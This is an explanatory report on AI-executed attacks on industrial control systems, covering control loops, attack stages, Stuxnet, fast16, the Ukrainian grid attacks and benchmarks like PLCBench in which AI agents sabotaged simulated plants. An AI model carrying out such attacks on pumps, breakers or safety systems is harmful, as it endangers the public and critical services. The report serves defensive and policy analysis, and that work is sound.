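# AI-executed attacks on industrial control systems

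## How an attack on a control system causes physical harm

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and software that measures and controls a physical process, such as pumping water, switching electric power or refining oil. These systems are part of operational technology (OT), the broader category of computing that acts on physical equipment, which also includes building controls and electronic door locks. OT is distinct from information technology (IT), the office computing used for email, accounts and files. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, all sixteen sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure use OT.

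Older control systems ran on specialized hardware with their own protocols and had little or no connection to outside networks. Owners have since adopted ordinary operating systems and network standards, and have connected their plants to the corporate network so that managers can see production figures and engineers can log in remotely. As a result, someone who breaks into a company's computers may be able to reach its pumps and breakers and do physical damage without visiting the site.

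The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran and probably took years to prepare. AI agents may shorten such preparation. In these programs, a language model picks an action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result before picking the next. How much time they could save depends on what the preparation involves, which depends on how a plant works.

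### The control loop

Most industrial control works as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank or the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction. The process responds, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

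The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Operators follow the process on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows readings and alarms and lets them change set points. Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, usually a standard computer with the manufacturer's software, and load it into the PLC from there. An intruder who controls the HMI can do whatever an operator can do. Controlling the engineering workstation gives the intruder more power, because it allows changes to the program itself.

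Dangerous processes often also have a safety system, with separate sensors, controllers and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It protects against an attacker mainly because it is separate from the control system. Designers traditionally gave safety systems no connection to the rest of the plant. Some newer products combine control and safety in one device or on one network, and NIST warns that a sophisticated attacker who compromises such a design could reach both.

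Many plants also keep protections that contain no computer. A relief valve opens when pressure lifts it, a dial gauge shows the true pressure when the screen is wrong, and a worker can close a hand valve whatever the PLC commands. But somebody may have to drive to a remote site to read the gauge or close the hand valve, and people react more slowly than automatic controls.

### A water tank with round numbers

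In an invented example, a town's water tank holds 100 cubic metres and contains 60. The town uses 10 cubic metres an hour, and the pump adds 20 an hour when it runs. Normally the PLC starts the pump when the tank falls to 50 and stops it at 70. An intruder takes over the PLC and keeps the pump on.

The tank now gains 10 cubic metres an hour and would overflow in four hours if the pump kept running. After two hours, at 80 cubic metres, an alarm sounds on the operator screen. After three hours, at 90, a float switch cuts the power to the pump. The switch is a mechanical device in the pump's supply cable, so no message over the network can change its setting. If the intruder has also falsified the screen so that it keeps showing 60 cubic metres, the alarm stays silent and the operator does nothing, but the water still stops at 90. The tank can overflow only if its float switch is missing or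 stuck. Even then, anyone who looks at the tank has time to phone the utility, and an operator half an hour away has time to come and switch the pump off by hand.

If the intruder turns the pump off instead, the float switch doesn't help, because it guards only against overfilling. The tank runs dry after six hours unless staff notice and start the pump by hand.

Operators have time to respond to a problem with the tank because it stores a lot of water compared with the flow in and out. Other equipment stores much less. When a circuit breaker opens, which takes a fraction of a second, the customers behind it lose power at once, and a fast-spinning machine can pass its safe speed before anyone notices. In those cases automatic limits have to prevent the harm, and manual control mostly determines how long the disruption lasts. For example, a crew that can close breakers by hand can end a blackout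 in hours when it might otherwise have lasted days.

### From breaking in to attacking the process

Copying files often completes an attack on an office network, but it may be only an early step in an attack on a plant. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) builds its widely used model around this difference. The model adapts the "kill chain" that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, a list of steps that an intruder must complete in order and that a defender can interrupt at any point. For control systems, the model splits the chain into two stages.

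The intrusion stage resembles ordinary espionage. The attackers research the target from public sources, choose a way in, enter, set up a channel so they can return, and then explore and copy information. Much of what they need is outside the control system, because companies keep engineering documents on the business network and suppliers have their own project files.

In the attack stage, the attackers use what they learned during the intrusion to develop an attack that works on this particular plant. They test it on similar or identically configured equipment, deliver it and set it off. Assante and Lee expected attackers to do the development outside the victim's network, where it is very hard for the victim to detect, because experiments on a running plant would expose them. Development can also be slow, so they expected that a long time might pass between the end of the intrusion and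 the attack. They noted that attackers who need test equipment may have to buy it, and that a government watching the market might notice an unusual purchase.

Attackers do not always go through both stages. Havex, malware that gathered data on control systems from thousands of sites over at least three years, completed the intrusion stage, but there was no documented sign of anything further when Assante and Lee wrote. Attackers can also skip almost all of the intrusion stage if a utility has left a controller exposed, meaning that anyone can reach it directly from the internet, because there is no network to break into.

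In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), Green, Krotofil and Abbasi objected that the model treats attack development as a single step and gives few details of how an attacker gets from reconnaissance to execution. The objection is fair, and it matters more now because AI may speed up some parts of that step but not others. The step can be divided into five kinds of work.

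| Kind of work | What it involves | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Getting to a place from which commands reach the equipment | Logging in to the utility's control network, or finding its PLC on the internet |
| Reconnaissance | Finding out which systems the target has, how they connect and what they control | Working out which of the utility's forty PLCs runs this pump |
| Process knowledge | Understanding the physics and engineering of the plant, including what would damage it and what would prevent the damage | Knowing that an overflow takes four hours and that a float switch acts after three |
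| Tailoring and testing | Fitting the attack to one site's equipment and process, and checking that it has the intended effect | Preparing a change for this model of PLC and trying it on a copy |
| Execution | Delivering the attack and keeping up its effect for long enough | Holding the pump on while the staff respond |

How much of each item in the table an attacker needs depends on the goal. Assante and Lee rated simply disrupting the control system as significantly easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, and easier than an attack that leaves the attacker able to strike again. An attacker who only wants to stop the pump can do without most of the items, while one who wants to break a particular machine at a chosen time, without the operators noticing, needs nearly all of them.

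Of the five, process knowledge is the one on which specialists disagree most about AI. Green and colleagues, who coined the term "process comprehension" for roughly the same thing, argued that it is hard to find in public and that people mostly build it up by working in real facilities. An attacker has to know how the system fails and which components to manipulate, and a hobbyist with downloaded tools probably wouldn't know this. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, took nearly the opposite view in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. She worries that AI can now take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so that anyone determined enough can learn about a plant's control loops. Both may be partly right. Textbooks and manuals explain how water treatment works in general, and a language model can help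 someone read them, but they don't cover the condition of a particular plant's equipment, such as whether the float switch in one tank has rusted stuck.

The same article reports that the security company Dragos saw several groups mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data from inside industrial networks. Dragos called this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences, which seems too strong. A map of the loops gives attackers much of the reconnaissance and some of the process knowledge they need, but they still have to build an attack, test it and make its effect last.

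### Part intrusion, part sabotage

Most ways of causing large physical harm require obtaining something harmful, such as explosives or poison, and people who buy, make or move such material risk discovery. An attacker on a control system can avoid this step because the hazards, such as chlorine, steam and high voltage, are already at the victim's site and controlled by computers. The attacker may be in another country. The main thing an attacker may still need to obtain is test equipment, such as a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is an ordinary industrial product.

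The attacker needs fewer materials but more engineering. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a study of Stuxnet, separates three layers of such an attack: the IT layer, through which the malware spreads; the control-system layer, where it manipulates the process; and the physical layer, where the damage occurs. Each layer has its own weaknesses. An attacker can't learn how much pressure a pipe can withstand from a flaw in an operating system, and a plant with badly outdated software may be physically robust.

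A command to a control system can succeed without causing physical harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on four commercial PLCs, each connected to simulated plants. To succeed, an agent had to cause a harmful physical condition and sustain it for a set time. Agents did this in 75 of 240 runs (31%). In another 62 runs, the agent changed something the process depended on but did not sustain the harmful condition for long enough. In 98 runs, it never obtained a valid reading from the controller. The remaining five runs ended somewhere between a valid reading and a relevant change.

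Among the 137 runs in which an agent reached the process, it still failed in 45%. The controller may overwrite a changed value with its own, or the value may have too little influence to matter. An incident report that mentions "access to the control system", or even "commands sent", is therefore not enough to establish the physical result. The 75 successes deserve equal weight, because the agents had no description of the controller's program or of which stored values belonged to which equipment, and had to work these out as they went.

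### Outcomes, from a blank screen to an injury

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue that describes what attackers do to control systems and defines the possible impacts. The catalogue does not rank impacts by severity, but five outcomes can be roughly ordered by their consequences.

1. Loss of view: staff can no longer see the state of the process, and someone has to restart equipment or run it by hand on site. The process itself may continue undisturbed.
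2. Loss of control: operators cannot issue commands, even after the attacker's interference has ended.
3. Interrupted service: the plant stops delivering its product, whether that is electricity, water or cars.
4. Damaged equipment: machines break or the surroundings suffer, and repair can take far longer than a restart.
5. Injury or death, among staff or the public.

MITRE reserves "loss" for lasting effects and uses "denial" for temporary ones, such as a screen that goes dark and recovers once the interference stops. In "manipulation", the screen or equipment keeps working but with the attacker's values in it. Manipulation can produce any of the outcomes on the scale, and it tends to cause the worst ones, since a dark screen at least alerts the operator. Disabling a safety system has no immediate effect, but the next fault or false command may then injure someone.

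The scale ranks kinds of harm but does not account for their size, though a week without water for a city is worse than one burnt-out pump. To address this, NIST offers sample thresholds that a company can adjust. Under these thresholds, an outage at several sites is high impact if recovery takes a day or more. Harm to workers is low impact if it requires first aid, moderate if it is a major injury, and high if somebody dies.

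### How often it happens

The most useful yearly count of attacks with physical consequences is in the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), a joint publication of the security company Waterfall and the incident database ICS STRIVE. The report counts 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. It includes only deliberate attacks that appear in public sources and had a physical effect in manufacturing, transport, building automation, heavy industry or critical industrial infrastructure. It excludes attacks on hospitals, telephone networks and shops.

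The count of 57 incidents defines "physical consequences" broadly enough to include production delays, even when the attack never touched a control system. It includes the shutdown of Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month in 2025, after what was apparently a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. It also includes a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because its satellite navigation was jammed. Two incidents are much closer to the subject of this report. Politically motivated hackers, or hacktivists, opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant, both through exposed equipment. The count excludes an attack on Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025, which was classed as a near miss because the power stayed on.

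In earlier years, about 30% of the incidents involved a direct compromise of operational technology (OT). In the rest, the owner shut down as a precaution, an office system the plant depended on failed, or a supplier or customer stopped operating. If the same share held in 2025, about 17 of the 57 incidents would have been direct compromises of OT. Nobody can check this estimate, because 65% of the public reports for that year had too little detail to show how the attack affected operations.

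Dale Peterson, a long-time commentator on control-system security, went through the same data and pointed out that 23 of the incidents were ransomware, down from 45 the year before, which accounts for most of the overall fall (*number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, 2026). States were behind three incidents and hacktivists behind 11. Waterfall's headline that attacks by these two groups had "doubled" refers to a rise from seven to 14, but attacks by states halved. Peterson concluded that the number is very small and has hardly changed since 2022.

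Waterfall expects the number of consequential OT breaches to grow again. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter, the company's vice president for industrial security, attributes the fall, the first in six years, to police action against ransomware gangs, turmoil among the criminals' suppliers and perhaps more guarded disclosure by victims, and considers none of these likely to last. Waterfall sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in forecasting more of them, but it did publish its full list of incidents for others to examine. It also regards its count as an underestimate. The undercount is probably smaller for the worst outcomes than for mild ones, since a wrecked plant or a death is hard to hide.

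### Three degrees of AI involvement

News reports use "AI attack" for operations with very different levels of human involvement. An operation is AI-assisted when a person runs it and a model writes code or analyses data. It is AI-executed when the model carries out most of the technical steps and a person sets the goals or corrects the model. It is autonomous when the model carries out the whole sequence without human help after the first instruction.

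In the water tank example, the operation is AI-assisted if a hacker pastes a PLC manual into a chatbot and asks what it means. It is AI-executed if an agent searches the utility's network and prepares the change to the pump while the hacker checks in occasionally to redirect it. It is autonomous if the hacker only names the town and the agent causes the flood without further direction.

The degrees of autonomy are hard to separate in practice, because one timely correction from an engineer can contribute more to an attack than a hundred routine steps by the model. The degree also depends on where the sequence begins. The agents in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues worked without human help, but only after someone had given them a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and the harmful objective. A more autonomous attack is not necessarily more dangerous, since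 a skilled team with a chatbot may well do more harm than an unsupervised agent that never gets a valid reading.

Ginter mentions that attacks automated with AI began to appear in 2025. Waterfall breaks down its yearly incident counts by attacker, country and industry but gives no share for AI, so the counts are little help in judging how common these attacks are.

### How much time a speed-up saves

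Suppose an operation consists of stages that follow one another, and stage i takes a time t_i. If AI makes that stage s_i times as fast, the whole operation takes

T' = Σ t_i / s_i

where the sum runs over all stages, and s_i is 1 for a stage that AI does not affect. Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

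In a hypothetical 12-month operation, the attackers spend four months on reconnaissance, which includes getting in and learning about the plant, and five months on tailoring and testing the attack. They spend the last three months waiting, perhaps for cold weather, a maintenance shutdown or an order from their government. Execution takes minutes, which is too short to affect the total.

| Speed-up | Reconnaissance | Tailoring and testing | Waiting | Total in months |
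|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Reconnaissance tenfold | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Tailoring and testing tenfold | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Both tenfold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.9 |

Making reconnaissance ten times faster shortens the operation by less than a third. If tailoring and testing are also ten times faster, the attackers are ready to strike after about four weeks of work instead of nine months, but the full operation still lasts 3.9 months. It would take at least three months however fast reconnaissance, tailoring and testing became.

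The formula holds only if the attack succeeds the first time. If a hastily tailored attack fails and the attackers have to repeat both the tailoring and the wait, the 3.9 months become 7.4, and the plant's owner is warned before the second attempt. The formula also holds only if every stage is necessary. For a vandal with an exposed controller and no particular aim, reconnaissance and tailoring may take only an afternoon, so a tenfold speed-up saves a few hours. The same vandal might instead use the speed to try a hundred controllers rather than ten, which the formula does not measure.

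## Stuxnet and the Natanz centrifuges

Stuxnet was designed to break centrifuges at Iran's guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz over months, without the operators finding out why. This took all five kinds of work, from access to execution, whereas a vandal with an exposed controller can skip much of the preparation. A researcher at a Belarusian security company announced the malware in July 2010, and specialists have since analysed it so thoroughly that it remains some of the best public evidence of what a tailored attack requires. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged making it.

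### What the software did

Enrichment increases the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links many of them into groups called cascades and passes the gas from one machine to the next. Natanz used a centrifuge called the IR-1, which broke often. PLCs ran the valves and motors.

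Stuxnet spread among Windows computers until it reached an engineering workstation. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the security company Symantec's main report on the malware, describes its goal as making the PLCs work the way the attacker intended while hiding the change from the operators. Stuxnet compared each controller's configuration with the one its makers were targeting. If the two did not match, it did not interfere with the process, so it infected computers around the world but aimed its physical damage at one installation.

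Langner shows that Stuxnet carried two different attacks. The older one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It worked through a protection system that Iran had added because its IR-1 centrifuges were so unreliable. When a centrifuge failed, valves isolated it and the rest of the cascade kept running. The newer attack changed the speed of the rotors. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a judgement that the older attack was about ten times as complex and stealthy as the newer one.

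While the older attack ran, it fed the controller's own program a recording of normal sensor data. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) notes that Symantec confirmed this finding three months after Langner published it. In the water tank example, a false screen misled only the operator, but the recording at Natanz misled both the operators and the plant's automatic logic, so nothing triggered the logic to intervene.

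### How many centrifuges broke

Stuxnet's code can show what it would do to a centrifuge, but estimates of how many it broke depend on regular counts of the machines at Natanz by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* (2010), David Albright and colleagues found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, cites later assessments that put the number at about 980, a fifth of the plant's total at the time.

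Some of those machines would have broken anyway. Albright and colleagues cite officials close to the agency who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. If 980 centrifuges were a fifth of the plant's total, the plant had about 4,900, and up to 490 could have failed in an ordinary year. Stuxnet therefore probably caused much of the loss, but perhaps not all of it.

The plant's output doesn't show whether Stuxnet slowed enrichment. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, around the time Iran was replacing centrifuges, and stayed at the higher level. But it was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, so Stuxnet may have prevented a larger increase.

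Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. Early claims ranged from three to five years, and Langner estimated about two. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) puts the delay at less than three months. Each estimate depends on how the programme would have progressed without Stuxnet, which nobody observed, so even an exact count of broken centrifuges would not reconcile them.

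Langner argues that the attackers deliberately limited the damage. In 2010 Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges in reserve, so wrecking every running machine at once would have revealed the attack without stopping enrichment for long. Wearing the machines out slowly left Iranian engineers to suspect their own work.

### How the attackers prepared

Some of the preparation left traces in the malware. The rest is known mainly from journalists who spoke to unnamed officials.

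| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Earliest trace of Stuxnet's development | Analysis of the malware |
| 2007 | An agent of Dutch intelligence enters Natanz | Press reports |
| November 2007 | Oldest known version is in circulation | Analysis of the malware |
| June 2009 to May 2010 | Later versions infect five organisations in Iran | Time stamps in the malware |
| Late 2009 or early 2010 | Iran replaces about 1,000 centrifuges | Inspectors' counts |
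| July 2010 | A security researcher announces the malware | Public record |

The two earliest dates from the malware come from *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), Symantec's analysis of the oldest known version. About four years passed between the first trace of development and the replacement of the centrifuges, though nobody outside the operation knows how much of that time the team spent working. Falliere and colleagues estimated that the programming alone took perhaps six months for five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers. Symantec had not yet found the older version, so this estimate probably leaves out a good deal of the work.

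**Intelligence on the plant.** The code matches the layout of the cascades at Natanz, so its makers must have had detailed plans. The account of how they got them comes from press reporting. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that a US-Israeli operation called Olympic Games began by planting a program in the plant's computers to map their connections and send the map back.

**Tests on real centrifuges.** Langner inferred from the complexity of the pressure attack that its makers had tested it on a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had run centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear complex. Sanger later reported that the United States had tested on machines that Libya surrendered when it gave up its nuclear programme. The reports and Langner's inference support each other, but neither government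 has published any record of the tests.

Symantec traced 12,000 Stuxnet infections to five organisations in Iran (McCaney, 2011, *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*). This fits Langner's view that the attackers infected contractors, whose engineers then carried the malware into the plant. According to Sanger, some of the people who brought it in were spies, and others did not know what was on their USB sticks.

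In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified one of the people involved as a Dutch engineer recruited by his country's intelligence service, and suggested that he brought Stuxnet in with a water pump. Langner disputed that a pump could carry it. A 2019 article co-written by the same reporter had described the agent as an Iranian. Several accounts therefore make it plausible that someone with physical access helped, but the details remain doubtful.

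**Revisions.** The oldest version spread only through infected project files, which engineers use to store a controller's program. Later versions spread much more aggressively and used the simpler attack on rotor speed. The attackers may have lost the person who delivered the earlier version and needed software that could get in without one. Langner dates the change of tactics to between 2008 and 2009 and thinks that by then the attackers had ambitions beyond delaying Iran. The new versions spread far beyond their targets, and researchers found them comparatively soon.

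### Earlier sabotage software, found in 2026

Stuxnet had at least one predecessor or contemporary. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of a sabotage program whose parts date from mid-2005. Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations and did not touch control systems. It spread to other computers on the same network so that anyone who repeated a calculation there would get a similar wrong answer. Symantec's *Fast16*, published a few weeks later, concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations for nuclear weapons research.

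SentinelLABS says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, while Symantec puts the gap at about two years. Symantec measures to Stuxnet's first known activity in 2007, and SentinelLABS apparently measures to its discovery in 2010. The gap between fast16 and the earliest trace of Stuxnet's development is only a few months, so the two projects may have overlapped.

In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. The public evidence for American involvement is suggestive at best. In a leaked list of other parties' malware that its operators might run into, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told them to ignore fast16. This suggests that someone at the NSA knew what fast16 was, but it doesn't establish who made it.

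Fast16 also shows that an attacker may have to adapt its malware again when its target changes software versions. Fast16 contained adaptations for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which Symantec says suggests that the attackers followed their targets' updates for years. The attackers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec speculates that the users had gone back to the older software when their results looked wrong. It is unknown whether fast16 delayed any weapon.

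### The argument that such attacks favour strong states

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the case to dispute what he called the cyber revolution thesis. The thesis holds that the internet gives weaker powers an advantage, makes attack easier than defence and undermines deterrence because attackers can stay anonymous. Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet supports the opposite view, because turning an intrusion into physical damage is so complex that cyberattacks add a little to the power of states that are already strong.

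Lindsay set out the costs in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, who thought security scholars were neglecting a serious new danger. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Lindsay notes that this figure excludes the infrastructure and experience that agencies such as the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad already had.

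Iran, by contrast, seems to have spent little on defence. It relied on default passwords and left publicly known flaws unfixed, and once Stuxnet was public, security researchers around the world gave it expert help for free. Lindsay also takes the years of reconnaissance and the limited damage as signs that the planners feared discovery. The attack worked only while it stayed secret, which limited how much damage it could do at once. This was part of a wider trade-off between speed, intensity and control.

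Slayton reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the attacker's net benefit in a given operation with the defender's. She finds that breaking into an information system is cheap, but causing a chosen physical effect is expensive because the attacker has to understand the process as well as the computers. She judges that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. In her account, intelligence was a major expense because engineers pass on much of what they know without writing it down, so someone has to spy on the ground. Skilled labour, rather than technology, made up most of the costs she identifies on both sides.

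Slayton herself warns against taking comfort from this. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme much more than the money they spent attacking and defending it, so a determined attacker may be willing to spend that much. The argument's larger weakness is that it rests on one operation with unusually demanding goals. Stuxnet's makers needed precision, secrecy and repeated effects against a guarded site, and an attacker who needs only one of these would spend less.

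### Which of these costs an AI agent could reduce

Slayton's term "skilled labour" covers hackers, nuclear engineers and the people who manage them, so AI may reduce this cost less than the term suggests. The hackers' share may have been small. Five to ten developers working for six months amount to 2.5 to 5 person-years. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, their work would cost $1 million to $2 million, less than 1% of the reported $300 million.

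The comparison is rough, because the $300 million also covered other projects and the labour estimate leaves out the older version. If the programming effort was ten times larger than estimated, it would still have cost only $10 million to $20 million, at most 7% of the budget. Even if an AI agent had done all the programming for free, the operation would have cost nearly as much.

Measuring the change in money understates it, however, because few people could do this work at any price. AI has made some of that expertise easier to replace. SentinelLABS reported that its original analysis of fast16 took an expert three weeks, and that a less experienced engineer could do it in 8 to 10 hours with help from AI models. If the expert worked 40-hour weeks, that is 12 to 15 times as fast.

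In July 2026 SentinelLABS published *Sol Searching* (reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*), which tested whether models could carry out the whole investigation. Earlier models had failed, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of three runs, though it made serious errors and people still reviewed the work at important points. *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement from SentinelLABS's parent company, SentinelOne, reports that two of six model families finished. The test measured how well a model understands existing software. An attacker would also have to build sabotage software and make it work on a machine.

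Stuxnet relied on unknown flaws in ordinary software to spread, and finding such flaws is closer to what models have already done. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several new flaws in real products, although it solved only 19 of 197 problems in the hardest set (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes a model that could find flaws and parts of exploits but fell short of the company's highest risk level because it did not complete attacks on its own. Newer models have overtaken it, so these results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

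Slayton's claim that the necessary knowledge is not generally held in computers was too strong even for its time. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes spyware that collected design documents to help with later attacks, including documents from makers of industrial systems. An agent could probably sort and interpret stolen documents much faster than a team of analysts. It could not recover unrecorded knowledge, such as how a worn IR-1 behaves when the pressure rises. The attackers could learn that only from someone who knew the machines or from machines of their own.

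AI affects the cost of test equipment less than any other cost. An agent could build a simulation to reduce the number of physical trials, but somebody would still have to check it against a real centrifuge, and centrifuges are among the most closely controlled goods. The cost of test equipment depends heavily on the target, since a person who wants to sabotage an ordinary pump can buy the same model.

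Whether an attack requires someone with physical access also depends on the target. People reportedly carried Stuxnet into Natanz, a step that software cannot perform by itself. That step is unnecessary at a plant with an outside connection.

That leaves the organisation, which Lindsay has since given more weight. In *Age of deception*, Lindsay (2025) argues that spies and hackers both depend on clandestine organisations and on weaknesses in the institutions they target, and that political context matters more than sophisticated technology. AI agents can replace some of an organisation's analysts and programmers, but they do not give a small group a foreign intelligence service willing to lend it an engineer, or a nuclear complex for testing. Lindsay and Slayton's argument is therefore still persuasive for a target like Natanz. It applies much less to a water utility with ordinary pumps and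 a controller on the internet, where an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could avoid most of Stuxnet's costs even without AI.

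## The attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish power systems

A power grid is in one respect an easier target than Natanz. Grid companies already open and close circuit breakers remotely, so an intruder who takes over the control software can cut the power with commands that operators use every day. Hackers whom investigators link to Russia did this in Ukraine in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. They also tried in April 2022 but failed. In December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at Polish energy sites, but no customers lost power or heat. The attacks in Ukraine all took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they indicate how fast skilled people could work without AI agents.

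Large power plants feed a high-voltage transmission network, and regional distribution networks carry the electricity on to homes and businesses. Substations along the way contain transformers, which change the voltage, and breakers, which connect or disconnect lines. A control centre monitors many substations and sends commands to a device in each one, which relays them to the breakers.

### December 2015: three companies within half an hour

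The attack of 23 December 2015 was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power cuts. The standard account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Assante and Lee, who devised the two-stage model of attacks on control systems, co-wrote it.

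More than six months before the attack, the attackers got into the office networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies by emailing infected documents to staff. They stole passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control networks. E-ISAC and SANS saw no code that exploited a software flaw. The attackers mostly used functions that the systems already offered.

Each of the three companies ran its grid with a different program, and the attackers learned to operate all of them. They found the devices that translate the control centre's commands for the substations. At one or more of the companies, they found the backup power supply for the company's own premises and arranged for it to fail along with the grid.

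The attackers wrote malicious firmware, the permanent software inside a device, for the translating devices. Once they had loaded it, the companies could no longer close the breakers from the control centre. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools on their own equipment, because success by luck seemed very unlikely. They inferred this from the attack's success, and nobody has reported finding the test equipment.

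On the day, the attackers took over the operator screens and opened the breakers, hitting all three companies within 30 minutes. They wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. About 225,000 customers lost power. E-ISAC and SANS reported at least 27 affected substations and suspected the true number was higher, while CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, gives more than 50.

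The outage lasted three hours at one company, and SecurityWeek reports that some outages lasted up to six. The companies restored power by switching to manual operation, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

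### December 2016: purpose-built software and a one-hour blackout

A year later the attackers hit a single transmission station north of Kyiv, and this time software sent the commands to the breakers. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the operation from logs and recovered files.

The attackers were in the office network by October 2016, and possibly since January. The first trace of them in the control network dates from 1 December. On 12 December they tried one administrator's password on more than 100 computers, which they addressed by name, so Slowik concluded that they had already mapped much of the network. They copied the attack software to its targets around 16 and 17 December.

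The software, known as CrashOverride or Industroyer, had modules for four communication standards that grid equipment uses. Each module works only with equipment that uses its standard, so the attackers had to find out which standard each target used. But the software was reusable, and Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* described it as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too. To slow the recovery, another component erased files used by MicroSCADA, a product that the engineering company ABB then made for supervising substations.

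Otherwise the attackers relied on ordinary tools. They stole passwords with a publicly available program, ran commands through standard Windows functions and apparently took part of one module from public source code. Slowik judged that the break-in did not require especially advanced skill, and that only the final effect called for specialised knowledge.

The blackout was short. According to Slowik (2018), it began at 23:53 on 17 December, and the grid company, Ukrenergo, switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. The Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* reports that a large part of Kyiv lost power and that operators had it back on after an hour, but gives no number of customers.

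The purpose-built software had therefore achieved less than people working the operator screens by hand in 2015. In a later paper for Dragos, Slowik explained the limited effect by suggesting that the attackers intended the blackout only as a first step and hoped to cause physical damage while the station's protective relays were disabled. These relays disconnect equipment when they detect a fault. The attackers had a tool for disabling them, but it did nothing because a programming mistake sent its messages to the wrong addresses.

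The theory would explain why the attackers put so much effort into a one-hour blackout. However, it is based on the software's design, and nobody outside the group knows the plan. A single test on a matching relay would probably have exposed the mistake. The attackers seem to have skipped or botched that test, although they had access to the victim's networks for at least several weeks and perhaps almost a year.

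### 2022: attacking with the victim's own software

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to cause a blackout with Industroyer2, a reworked version of the 2016 software. A second CyOTE *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes the target as a regional energy provider. Ukraine's government response team, working with the security company ESET, said it had prevented the outage.

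The October attack did cut the power, and it used even less new software. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues investigated it for Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023), they attribute it to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence that investigators also hold responsible for the 2015 attack.

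The attackers were in the victim's office network by June. From there they reached a computer that ran MicroSCADA for the victim's substations, and they may have had access to it for up to three months. On 10 October they used a program that comes with MicroSCADA to give it a list of commands. Investigators could not recover the list, but Proska and colleagues think it contained commands to open the substations' breakers. The power cut coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city.

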